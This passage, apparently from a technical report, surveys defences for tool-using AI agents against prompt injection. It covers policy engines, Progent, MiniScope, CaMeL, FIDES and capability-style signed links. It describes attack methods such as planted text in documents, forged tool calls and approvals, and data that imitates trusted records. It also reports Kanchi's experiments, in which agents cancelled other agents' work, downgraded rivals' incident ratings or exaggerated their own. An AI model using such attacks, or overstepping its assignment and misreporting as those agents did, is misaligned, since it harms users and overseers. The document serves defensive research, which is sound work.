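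Since June 2026, rules can also use the results of Guardrails, AWS's content filters (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A rule could then refuse a ticket because a filter has found sensitive information in it, but that part of the decision is only as reliable as the filter.

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the policy engine evaluates requests that pass through AgentCore's gateway, a service that connects agents to tools. The support assistant invokes its ticket function directly, so a Cedar rule would not yet affect those calls. The company would first have to put the function behind the gateway and remove `lambda:InvokeFunction` from the assistant's role. The policy engine depends on this narrower role because, if the permission remained, code on the assistant's machine or someone with stolen credentials could bypass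 the gateway.

In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several AWS security services, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS specialists published guidance on securing AI agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes their principle that "the model is never the control". They consider refusing tool calls by default the most important design pattern, and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as ways to implement it. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice, though both tools are open source.

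The guidance also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. A limit on tickets per hour, for example, would stop the flood of false tickets that IAM can't prevent.

### What agent frameworks check by default

A company that builds an agent with a popular framework might assume that the framework already checks tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public source code of three of them to find out what happens between the model's output and the tool. ("Capability" here means only that an agent can use a tool, and has nothing to do with Hardy's unforgeable tickets.)

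| Framework | What it checks by default | What it doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists, and usually that the arguments have the right form | Whether this caller may use these values |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | The same |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and within the scope of the Stripe key | Whether the model may choose this amount, customer or payment |

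An attacker's account number has the same format as a merchant's, so a format check accepts both. Developers can add checks, including human approval, but none of the three frameworks rejects unauthorised values by default. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may run further checks.

Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a scripted model output that called a tool to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the tool against a mock payment system. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own policy engine, blocked the same call when placed in front of the tool, because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate also caps payments and requires a key that prevents accidental repeats. It blocks a call if anything goes wrong during the check.

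Even a simple check like this can be flawed. An early version of ScopeGate refused payments greater than the ceiling, but in one test it allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that makes every such comparison false. The corrected version requires a finite amount between zero and the ceiling, and it blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal.

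These tests are weaker evidence of how often ScopeGate would block legitimate calls. It allowed all ten in the main test, but a check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

### Where the check has to stand

A check on the model's input or output works only if the tool call comes from the model. In several of the CoreBreak attacks, forged tool calls ran without the model, so neither its instructions nor the filters around it had any effect.

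The Hacker News (2026) reports that Vercel's software now accepts a request only if it matches a one-time authorisation, which the software creates when the model makes that exact call. For the shortcut in Strands, AWS changed the documentation instead of the code. AWS now tells developers to build the message history from their own application, not from anything a caller can influence.

A policy engine directly in front of the tool evaluates every call, whatever its source. It would refuse a ticket for 5802 whether the ticket was forged or the model requested it because of planted text. It would allow a forged ticket for 4711, because the customer number is right. Vercel's check would stop both forgeries but neither injected call, because the model did make those calls. A company may therefore need both kinds of check.

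The facts the rules rely on need protection too. If the assistant could edit the record of which file is open, it could make any ticket satisfy the rule. Some agents in Baig and colleagues' tests made a similar edit when they changed the hotel recorded for the session.

### Rules for a task nobody foresaw

An administrator can write the support assistant's rules by hand because its job never changes. An agent that takes open-ended requests needs different rules for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write them. Mellafe Zuvic rejects any use of a model's output in a policy, even during drafting, because text that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the rule.

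Progent's answer is to let untrusted text tighten the rules freely but not loosen them. It works like this:

1. A model drafts a policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else.
2. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the policy and blocks any call that it doesn't allow.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies.

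Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent adopts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If the new policy allows even one call that the old one didn't, someone has to approve it.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be sent to the user on Slack, so Progent requests approval to expand the agent's permissions. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow only that recipient. One of the recent messages contains planted text that asks the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. That would require another expansion, which the approver can refuse. But Alice's legitimate tasks also arrived by email, so the approver has to distinguish them from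 the planted request.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that the task-completion rate on AgentDojo fell slightly without an attack, from 79.4% to 76.3%, and rose under attack, from 54.0% to 61.3%. The rise is probably because an agent that Progent blocks gets a message telling it to carry on with the user's task.

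The low attack rate came from the policies GPT-4o wrote, which seldom allowed what the attacker wanted, rather than from the solver's guarantee. In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's findings blocked nothing. The first draft of these policies, with no later updates, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. This is encouraging, but the headline figures depend on a model's judgement.

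Other researchers have found Progent less effective or more disruptive:

- *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that 24 of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded (3.8%) and that the agent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks (60.8%).
- *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another rival, measured a utility of 93.7% for Progent on one set of tasks and 69.2% on another. It blames a structural limit of lists of permitted calls.
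- *INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable gain in security, and utility fell by 64 to 75% on three of the four models with such measurements. It tested its own adaptation of Progent for agents that work through a command shell, and doesn't extend the conclusion to other versions.

The rivals benefit if Progent looks worse, and differences in models and settings may account for some of the gap. Still, the results suggest that how much work is lost depends heavily on the agent. A shell is a single tool that accepts almost any command, which may make it hard to list the permitted calls in advance.

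Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid model-written rules altogether. Their system uses OAuth scopes, the permissions that services such as Gmail already offer to outside applications. Each scope opens a set of methods, the individual operations of the service. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call. With *x*ₛ = 1 if the agent gets scope *s* and 0 if not, the solver minimises

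Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ.

The penalty for a scope depends on how many methods it opens, so a scope that opens ten harmless methods for reading gets a higher penalty than one that opens a single method for deleting files. Developers can substitute other penalties. The user then chooses whether to allow the scopes always, once, for this session or never, much as on a phone.

MiniScope's evaluation contains no attack-success or task-completion rates, so it can't be compared with Progent on those measures. In the evaluation, the system added 1 to 6% to the running time. Language models given MiniScope's job of choosing scopes often chose too many. On average, their choices opened 1.04 to 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's, depending on the model and the task. MiniScope's solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude with more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested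 scopes that opened 50 methods, although its advertised read-only functions required scopes that opened only 32.

MiniScope can't stop planted text from causing a different call within a scope the user has granted, or the same call with different arguments. For example, a scope for sending messages covers every recipient. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should also measure how often such systems refuse legitimate calls and how much work they give users. MiniScope's designers estimated the work for users by simulating three months of Gmail use. The user had to confirm 18 to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

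### What a person can usefully approve

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that a person approve every high-impact action, however confident the system is. Low-impact actions can run unattended when confidence is high. Approval works best for actions that are rare, serious and easy to check, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, where a clerk can compare the new account number with one the company already holds. It is a poor fit for summaries, because the clerk would have to read the whole PDF to check one, which is the work the assistant was meant to save.

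Shi and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or approve a malicious address. The result shows that a perfect reviewer using Progent could stop the tested attacks, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would make the right choice. Neither Progent's nor MiniScope's evaluation tested real users.

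In an example from Zhu and colleagues' paper, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope then prompts the user to approve full access to Gmail, which covers both sending and deleting messages. The user in the example refuses, but a busy user might approve deletion too, because the reply does require permission to send.

The support clerk who refunds €900 because of a false summary has the same difficulty, since he approved the payment based on text the attacker had influenced. The approval screen should therefore show the exact amount and recipient from the pending call, next to the original invoice and the company's record of the dispute. Ordinary code should assemble the screen, because planted text can influence any explanation the model writes.

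Attackers can also forge an approval. One of the CoreBreak flaws was in the confirmation step of Google's Agent Development Kit, which holds a sensitive tool call until a person approves it. The software didn't check that the confirmation matched the original call's tool and arguments, The Hacker News reports. So an attacker who could add events to the session's history could supply a confirmation that nobody had given. Google has since added the missing checks.

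### When an agent takes over someone else's work

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested a check on tool calls on agents that nobody had attacked. Companies usually grant permissions by role but assign work by task, so an agent can often change things that belong to a colleague. The actions assigned to an agent are a subset of those the platform permits. Kanchi counts a permitted action as a crossing if it falls outside that subset and changes something. A delegation map, a written record of which agent owns which resource, determines the subset.

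Each of two simulated workplaces had two agents running the same model. In the first, each agent had to prepare a software release before a deadline and could cancel the other's jobs. In the second, each agent had to resolve a security incident in time, and both needed the same escalation slot, which went to the incident with the higher severity rating. An agent could get ahead by lowering the rating of the other's incident, which counted as a crossing, or by exaggerating the rating of its own, which did not.

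In the release setting, Kanchi varied how the options appeared to the agent. The table shows how many of 52 runs included a crossing when the agents' rewards depended on beating each other.

| How the action against the other agent appeared | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the necessary tool and permission throughout, but permission alone did not produce crossings. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never crossed in 100 runs across both settings. Their stated reasons were mostly about harm to the other agent and fairness, and seldom about the limits of their assignment.

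Kanchi then tested two defences in the incident setting, with 40 runs for each model and defence. Hard enforcement is ordinary code that refuses any action on a resource the map assigns to someone else. The judge is a smaller language model that reads the map and the proposed call, then allows or refuses the call.

| Model | Crossings, no defence | Crossings, either defence | Missed deadlines, no defence | Missed deadlines, hard enforcement | Missed deadlines, judge |
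|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

A missed deadline here means that the other agent failed to resolve its incident in time, although both could have succeeded.

Kanchi cautions that hard enforcement eliminates crossings "by construction", because it refuses the same actions that the experiment counts as crossings. Its zeros therefore only confirm that the code works. The fall in missed deadlines is better evidence, because it shows that blocking the crossings also prevented most of the harm. The judge's zeros are informative too, because the judge is a model and could have misread the map. The judge made no false refusals by the study's main definition, but it added 10 to 30 model calls to each run.

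These were easy conditions for a defence. The map was clear and never changed, there were only two agents, and neither tried to deceive the judge. The experiment also excluded planted text. Hard enforcement would refuse the same calls if planted text had caused them, but the judge is a language model and might be influenced by the arguments it reads.

### A permitted call with false content

Some agents in the defended runs still exaggerated the severity of their own incidents. Neither defence stopped this, because each agent was changing a resource it owned. In one run with the judge as the defence, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline, which accounts for the single 1 in the table.

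The Cedar rule for tickets has the same gap. Planted text in customer 4711's file can produce a ticket for 4711 stating that the company has agreed to a €900 refund. The caller, tool and customer number are all correct, so the engine allows the call. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop such attacks, and they removed two from AgentDojo that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. A role can't separate a true ticket from a false one because it limits actions, not purposes. A policy engine can examine more of the action, but it can detect a false ticket only if it has something trustworthy to compare the contents with.

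Sometimes the company has a record to check the agent's claim against. If its billing system records every agreed refund, the ticket function could have a separate field for refunds, and a rule could require a matching record before anyone can fill it in. Kanchi similarly recommends checking what agents report about their own work, and notes that the correct severity has to come from a source other than the agent. Someone still has to anticipate the false claim, add the field and write the rule. The guarantees of such a system depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write them, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out about Progent.

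The ticket also needs a free-text description, because customers report faults that no list of fields can cover. The model can still state in that description that the company has agreed to a refund, and a clerk may believe it.

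## Can untrusted text be kept from choosing the action?

In every version of the support assistant so far, one model has read the customer's PDF and chosen the next tool call. Roles and policy engines limit which calls succeed, but the PDF can still influence which call the model chooses. Some designs split the two jobs, so the part of the program that chooses actions never reads the PDF.

The patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models probably can't offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which useful agents a company can build if it gives up some generality.

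### A reader with no powers

Suppose the company divides the assistant into a reader and an actor. The reader sends the PDF's text to a model that has no tools, under a role that allows nothing except calling that model. It must return exactly three values:

- the type of document, which is an invoice, a contract or a fault description
- one team from a list of five
- yes or no, for whether the customer disputes a charge

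Ordinary code rejects any other output. The actor, which is also ordinary code, takes the three values and files a ticket from a template. It gets the customer's number from the folder that holds the file, and never reads the PDF.

The reader has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 possible outputs, so the PDF can pass on at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits of information. An attacker who completely controls the reader's model can only choose among 30 tickets. None of these tickets contains a rival's prices or goes to customer 5802, and no output contains a request for another customer's contract.

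The attacker can still get an undisputed invoice marked as disputed, but he could do that by disputing it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about an agent that looks for invoices among many files. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but its author could achieve the same result by sending a real one.

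This version of the assistant can no longer write summaries, though, which were its main job. It can't explain why a customer disputes a charge or describe a fault that doesn't fit the template. The company could let the reader return a free-text summary for the clerk, which the actor would store without passing it to a model. That would restore the summaries, but they could again include the false claim that the company agreed to refund €900.

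### What each pattern gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which differ in how much influence untrusted text can have and how much work the agent can still do.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any action off the list, and any use of the results | Get a wrong action from the list, if he writes the request |
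| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing course after reading | Change what the planned calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Free text from the documents | Falsify the value for his own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and handles untrusted text only by reference, and another reads it without tools | Planning that depends on the wording of the text | Falsify what the reading model returns |
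| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads anything untrusted | Steps that the program didn't foresee | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The code deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Answers that draw on the user's own wording | Plant text in the data that the agent retrieves |

In the paper's example of the second pattern, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the whole body of the email.

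### CaMeL writes the plan as code

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system that writes a program first. For the support assistant, a simplified and made-up plan could look like this:

```
text    = read_upload(chosen_file)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this document", text)
write_summary(chosen_file, summary)
file_ticket(chosen_customer, "billing", summary)
```

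Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL produces and runs such a plan:

1. A planning model receives the user's request, and nothing untrusted, and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a second model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
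4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value that record where the value came from and who may read it. It tracks them as the plan computes new values from old ones.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense, because they describe a value and carry no authority to use anything.

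The hidden paragraph in the invoice can't make this plan read another customer's contract, because the plan was complete before the interpreter opened the PDF. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states formally that an injection can't add calls to a fixed plan and can only make an answer wrong.

Untrusted text that can't change the plan can still misdirect an action by causing the second model to return a wrong answer. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the second model for Bob's email address, and sends a note about a meeting to that address. Someone who posts in the channel may be able to substitute his own address for Bob's. The address is labeled as coming from the channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the note, even when the address really is Bob's.

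The labels allow finer distinctions than a sandbox that only permits or forbids a kind of traffic. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where planted text can still lead the model to send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL, by contrast, can check where the message's contents came from.

### FIDES hides text as it arrives

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time and sees the trusted results of earlier calls, instead of starting with a complete plan. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

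The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a separate model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then marks the whole conversation as untrusted. Before each tool call, code checks two kinds of policy. A call with serious consequences may run only if the model chose it in a trusted conversation. A call that sends information may run only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

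For the second check, FIDES combines labels by intersection. Suppose staff and customer 4711 may read 4711's contract, and staff and customer 5802 may read 5802's invoice. For text that draws on both, the permitted readers are

{staff, 4711} ∩ {staff, 5802} = {staff}.

A ticket in 5802's account that contains such text would fail the check, whatever the text says.

FIDES can also label a value with its form. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy may let the model read it and still take serious actions afterwards. A free-text answer could carry new instructions, so the model may not take serious actions after reading one. Costa and colleagues left fixed-form answers, such as yes or no, out of their main tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

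### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which contains 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In the attack they used, the planted text names the agent's actual tools. They ran the tests with GPT-4o and compared FIDES with a basic agent loop, both with and without policy checks:

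| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. The injection counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but the researchers rejected after inspecting them.

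The zeros come from the policy checks, which also stopped every attack on the basic agent. Hiding text in variables mainly lets the agent finish more tasks under those checks. Costa and colleagues report that, with the checks on for both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent. But average task completion across the four settings fell from about 84% for the undefended agent to 50% for FIDES with the checks on.

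A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES beat the basic agent by 16% with the checks on and trailed it by 6.3% with the checks off. Both models date from 2024, so the loss may well be smaller with a current model.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls the loss on AgentDojo comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *SecureClaw*, which presents a rival system, reports its own adapted run of CaMeL, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The comparison does not include an undefended agent.

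CaMeL's policy checks may explain part of the disagreement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. A completion rate for CaMeL therefore means little unless the policies in force are also reported.

### Attacks on the values

An attacker who can't change the plan can still try to falsify the data it uses. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines text that imitates trusted records instead of giving orders. In one example, an attacker sends an email whose body contains punctuation that resembles the separators between email records. The mail software treats the email as one message from the attacker, but the model reads it as two messages, the second of which appears to come from Alice.

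Even an inexact imitation of a boundary can work. Escaping can protect a database by marking special characters so that the database treats them as plain text, but the models often treated escaped characters as real boundaries. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the attacks succeeded 31.3 to 43.3% of the time on data in JSON, a common format for tool results, and 33.3 to 100% of the time on web page elements.

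A filter for planted instructions can't catch false data that contains none, and the agent keeps doing the task its user set. Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the planner doesn't help either, because the reading model returns the attacker's value and the plan uses it. In tests with GPT-5.2 against leading defences for agents, ordinary planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but false data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Choi and colleagues conclude that labels like CaMeL's can stop these attacks only if detailed policies govern how each action may use the data.

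The support assistant has the same weakness. If its plan uses the reading model to check whether the company has agreed to a refund, an invoice could include text that looks like the billing team's record of that agreement. The reading model would then return "yes", which is a valid answer in the right form.

Choi and colleagues found that adding random characters to the field names in each tool result is a partial remedy. An attacker who couldn't guess the characters succeeded at most 3% of the time. The method works only for data with named fields or identifiers, so it wouldn't protect the text of a PDF. Removing suspicious punctuation also stopped most attacks, but it damaged ordinary content such as file paths, and GPT-5.2's accuracy on harmless JSON questions fell from 84.8% to 67.9%.

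When a plan contains a choice, an attacker can change what the agent sees on a screen so that it takes a harmful branch, even though the plan itself is legitimate. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. Policies for agents that use a screen are hard to write, because what a click does depends on what is on the screen.

A branch can also leak information that the labels are supposed to protect. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a plan branches on the reading model's answer about some private notes. Planted text makes that answer depend on what the notes say, so an observer who sees which branch the plan took learns one bit about them.

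Garby and colleagues found two similar gaps in CaMeL. When a plan takes a branch that depends on a secret, CaMeL labels any variable the branch changes as secret. If the plan skips the branch, the variable keeps its old label, even though its unchanged value also reveals the secret. The second gap is in the loop that retries blocked plans. CaMeL doesn't track labels through this loop, so if a secret affects whether a policy blocks a plan, repeated runs can leak the whole secret one bit at a time.

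Their own system tracks labels through every step, and they verified its security theorems with a proof checker. The system resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without its policies.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. A company can then set rules for a whole plan, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If any path through the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

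### A signed link in place of a role

These systems add labels and checks to programs that still hold broad authority. Hardy's remedy was to pass a name together with the authority to use it, and cloud storage already offers something similar. A program that may read a file in S3 can create a signed link, called a presigned URL. The link specifies one file, one operation and an expiry time, and includes a signature computed from the program's credentials. Changing the file's name in the link invalidates the signature. Google Cloud and Azure offer similar links.

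Suppose the clerk picks an invoice. A small dispatcher running outside the agent's machine then creates two links, one for reading that invoice and one for writing its summary, and gives both links to the assistant's code. The administrator removes all storage permissions from the assistant's role, so the role now covers only the ticket function.

If planted text then names another customer's contract, the assistant has no authority to read it. The assistant also cannot overwrite another customer's summary. Someone who steals the role's credentials gets no access to storage.

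A session policy for the task would limit the assistant to the same two files, but if the dispatcher omits the policy, the assistant gets everything its role allows. Omitting a link is safer because the assistant can't open the file, so somebody notices the mistake.

As with a session policy, the dispatcher must take the file's name from the clerk's choice, not from the model. For a batch of uploads, it should start a separate session for each file so the model never chooses among links.

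The main risk is that a signed link leaks, because anyone who has it can use it repeatedly until it expires. If the link is part of the model's text, planted instructions could get the model to copy it into a ticket. The customer would learn nothing new about their own invoice from the reading link, but with the writing link they could replace the summary with anything, without having to fool the model.

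The assistant's code should therefore hide the links from the model and let it refer to "the document" and "the summary". The dispatcher should also set the links to expire within minutes. If the dispatcher's role has a network condition like the one in the assistant's policy, the links won't work from outside the company's network.

A signed link also identifies a location in storage, not the file's contents. If customers can upload a new file under an old name, a customer could replace a harmless invoice after the clerk has looked at it and before the assistant reads it. If the bucket keeps earlier versions, the dispatcher can sign a link to a specific version instead.

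### Checking the object instead of its name

The same gap between a name and what it refers to has caused problems for programming agents. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) examines attacks in which a security check approves a name and a later step applies that name to something else. In one disclosed case, six programming assistants wrote to what looked like a project file but was a symbolic link, which redirected the write to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval prompts showed the name of the link.

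Commey assumes that prompt injection has already succeeded. The attacker controls the model, the agent program and all the code it runs, and may have planted files in the project beforehand. The operating system, the person who writes the policy and the person who approves requests remain trustworthy.

The system puts the agent in a sandbox where it can't open project files, start programs or use the network itself. It can only send requests to a broker, which handles a request to read a file like this:

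1. The broker follows any links to find the actual file.
2. It applies the policy to that file, whatever name the agent used.
3. If the policy requires approval, a person sees the actual file's name. The approval covers that file and that request, works once and expires after ten minutes.
4. When the broker opens the file, it checks that this is still the one it approved.

Any program that the broker starts for the agent runs in a second sandbox, which enforces the same rules about files.

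Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against this system and several simpler ones:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for a person to review | Multi-step jobs completed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 7 |
| List of permitted tools | 66 | 0 | 7 |
| The list, plus a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 7 |
| Broker without the agent's sandbox | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Full system | 2 | 14 | 4 |

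Both successful attacks on the full system sent a secret key to a permitted address, one in encoded form and one in two pieces. Preventing them would require tracking where data came from, as CaMeL and FIDES do, or keeping secrets away from any agent that can send data out.

Three of the seven jobs failed because the system forbids or doesn't support something they needed, such as letting one program start another. Of the 46 single operations, 43 worked, with eight approval prompts. A request that did nothing took about four milliseconds.

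The tests cover one small project on a Mac, and no language model took part. They don't show how well a busy person would handle the 14 attacks held for review. While building the tests, Commey found eight flaws in the system itself, seven of which were gaps between a name and the object it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, and the agent then pointed the link at a file of passwords and used the approval.

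### When the next step depends on the document

A fixed plan suits the support assistant because every document gets the same treatment. Costa and colleagues define the tasks for which this is possible. Let *T*(*d*) be the set of action sequences, including the final answer, that complete a task when the data are *d*. One sequence fixed in advance can do the job only if

⋂ *T*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection runs over all the data the agent might meet. In other words, at least one sequence has to work every time.

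About 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks fail this test, compared with 5% of its workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these, because the model is no longer allowed to make a payment once it has read the file.

A plan can include branches for the cases its writer foresees. If the support assistant's plan sends fault descriptions to one team and invoices to another, an attacker can choose between those branches but cannot add a new one. Such a plan cannot handle a request to do whatever the customer's letter asks, because the actions would come from the letter.

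Labels can't settle such cases because they record only where an instruction came from. Siu and colleagues argue that a defence must also check whether following the instruction serves the user.

Someone also has to supply the labels and policies. AgentDojo came without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's own attacks used it. They assumed that only an email's sender and recipients were permitted to read it, although people may have shared it more widely. FIDES could also let a classifier relabel a document as trusted if it detects no injection, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the classifier.

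Exceptions make the policies harder to review. Garby and colleagues point out that when FIDES lets a yes-or-no answer through, nobody can tell from that run whether the answer was a harmless exception or a leak. Choi and colleagues warn that the detailed policies needed to guard against false data take a lot of work to write and maintain because agents use so many tools, and they know of no practical way to generate accurate ones automatically.

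For the support assistant, the company would have to work out who could have written each field it stores. The customer number comes from the sign-in system, but the customer may have typed the company name beside it, and the notes on an old ticket may quote one of the customer's PDFs.
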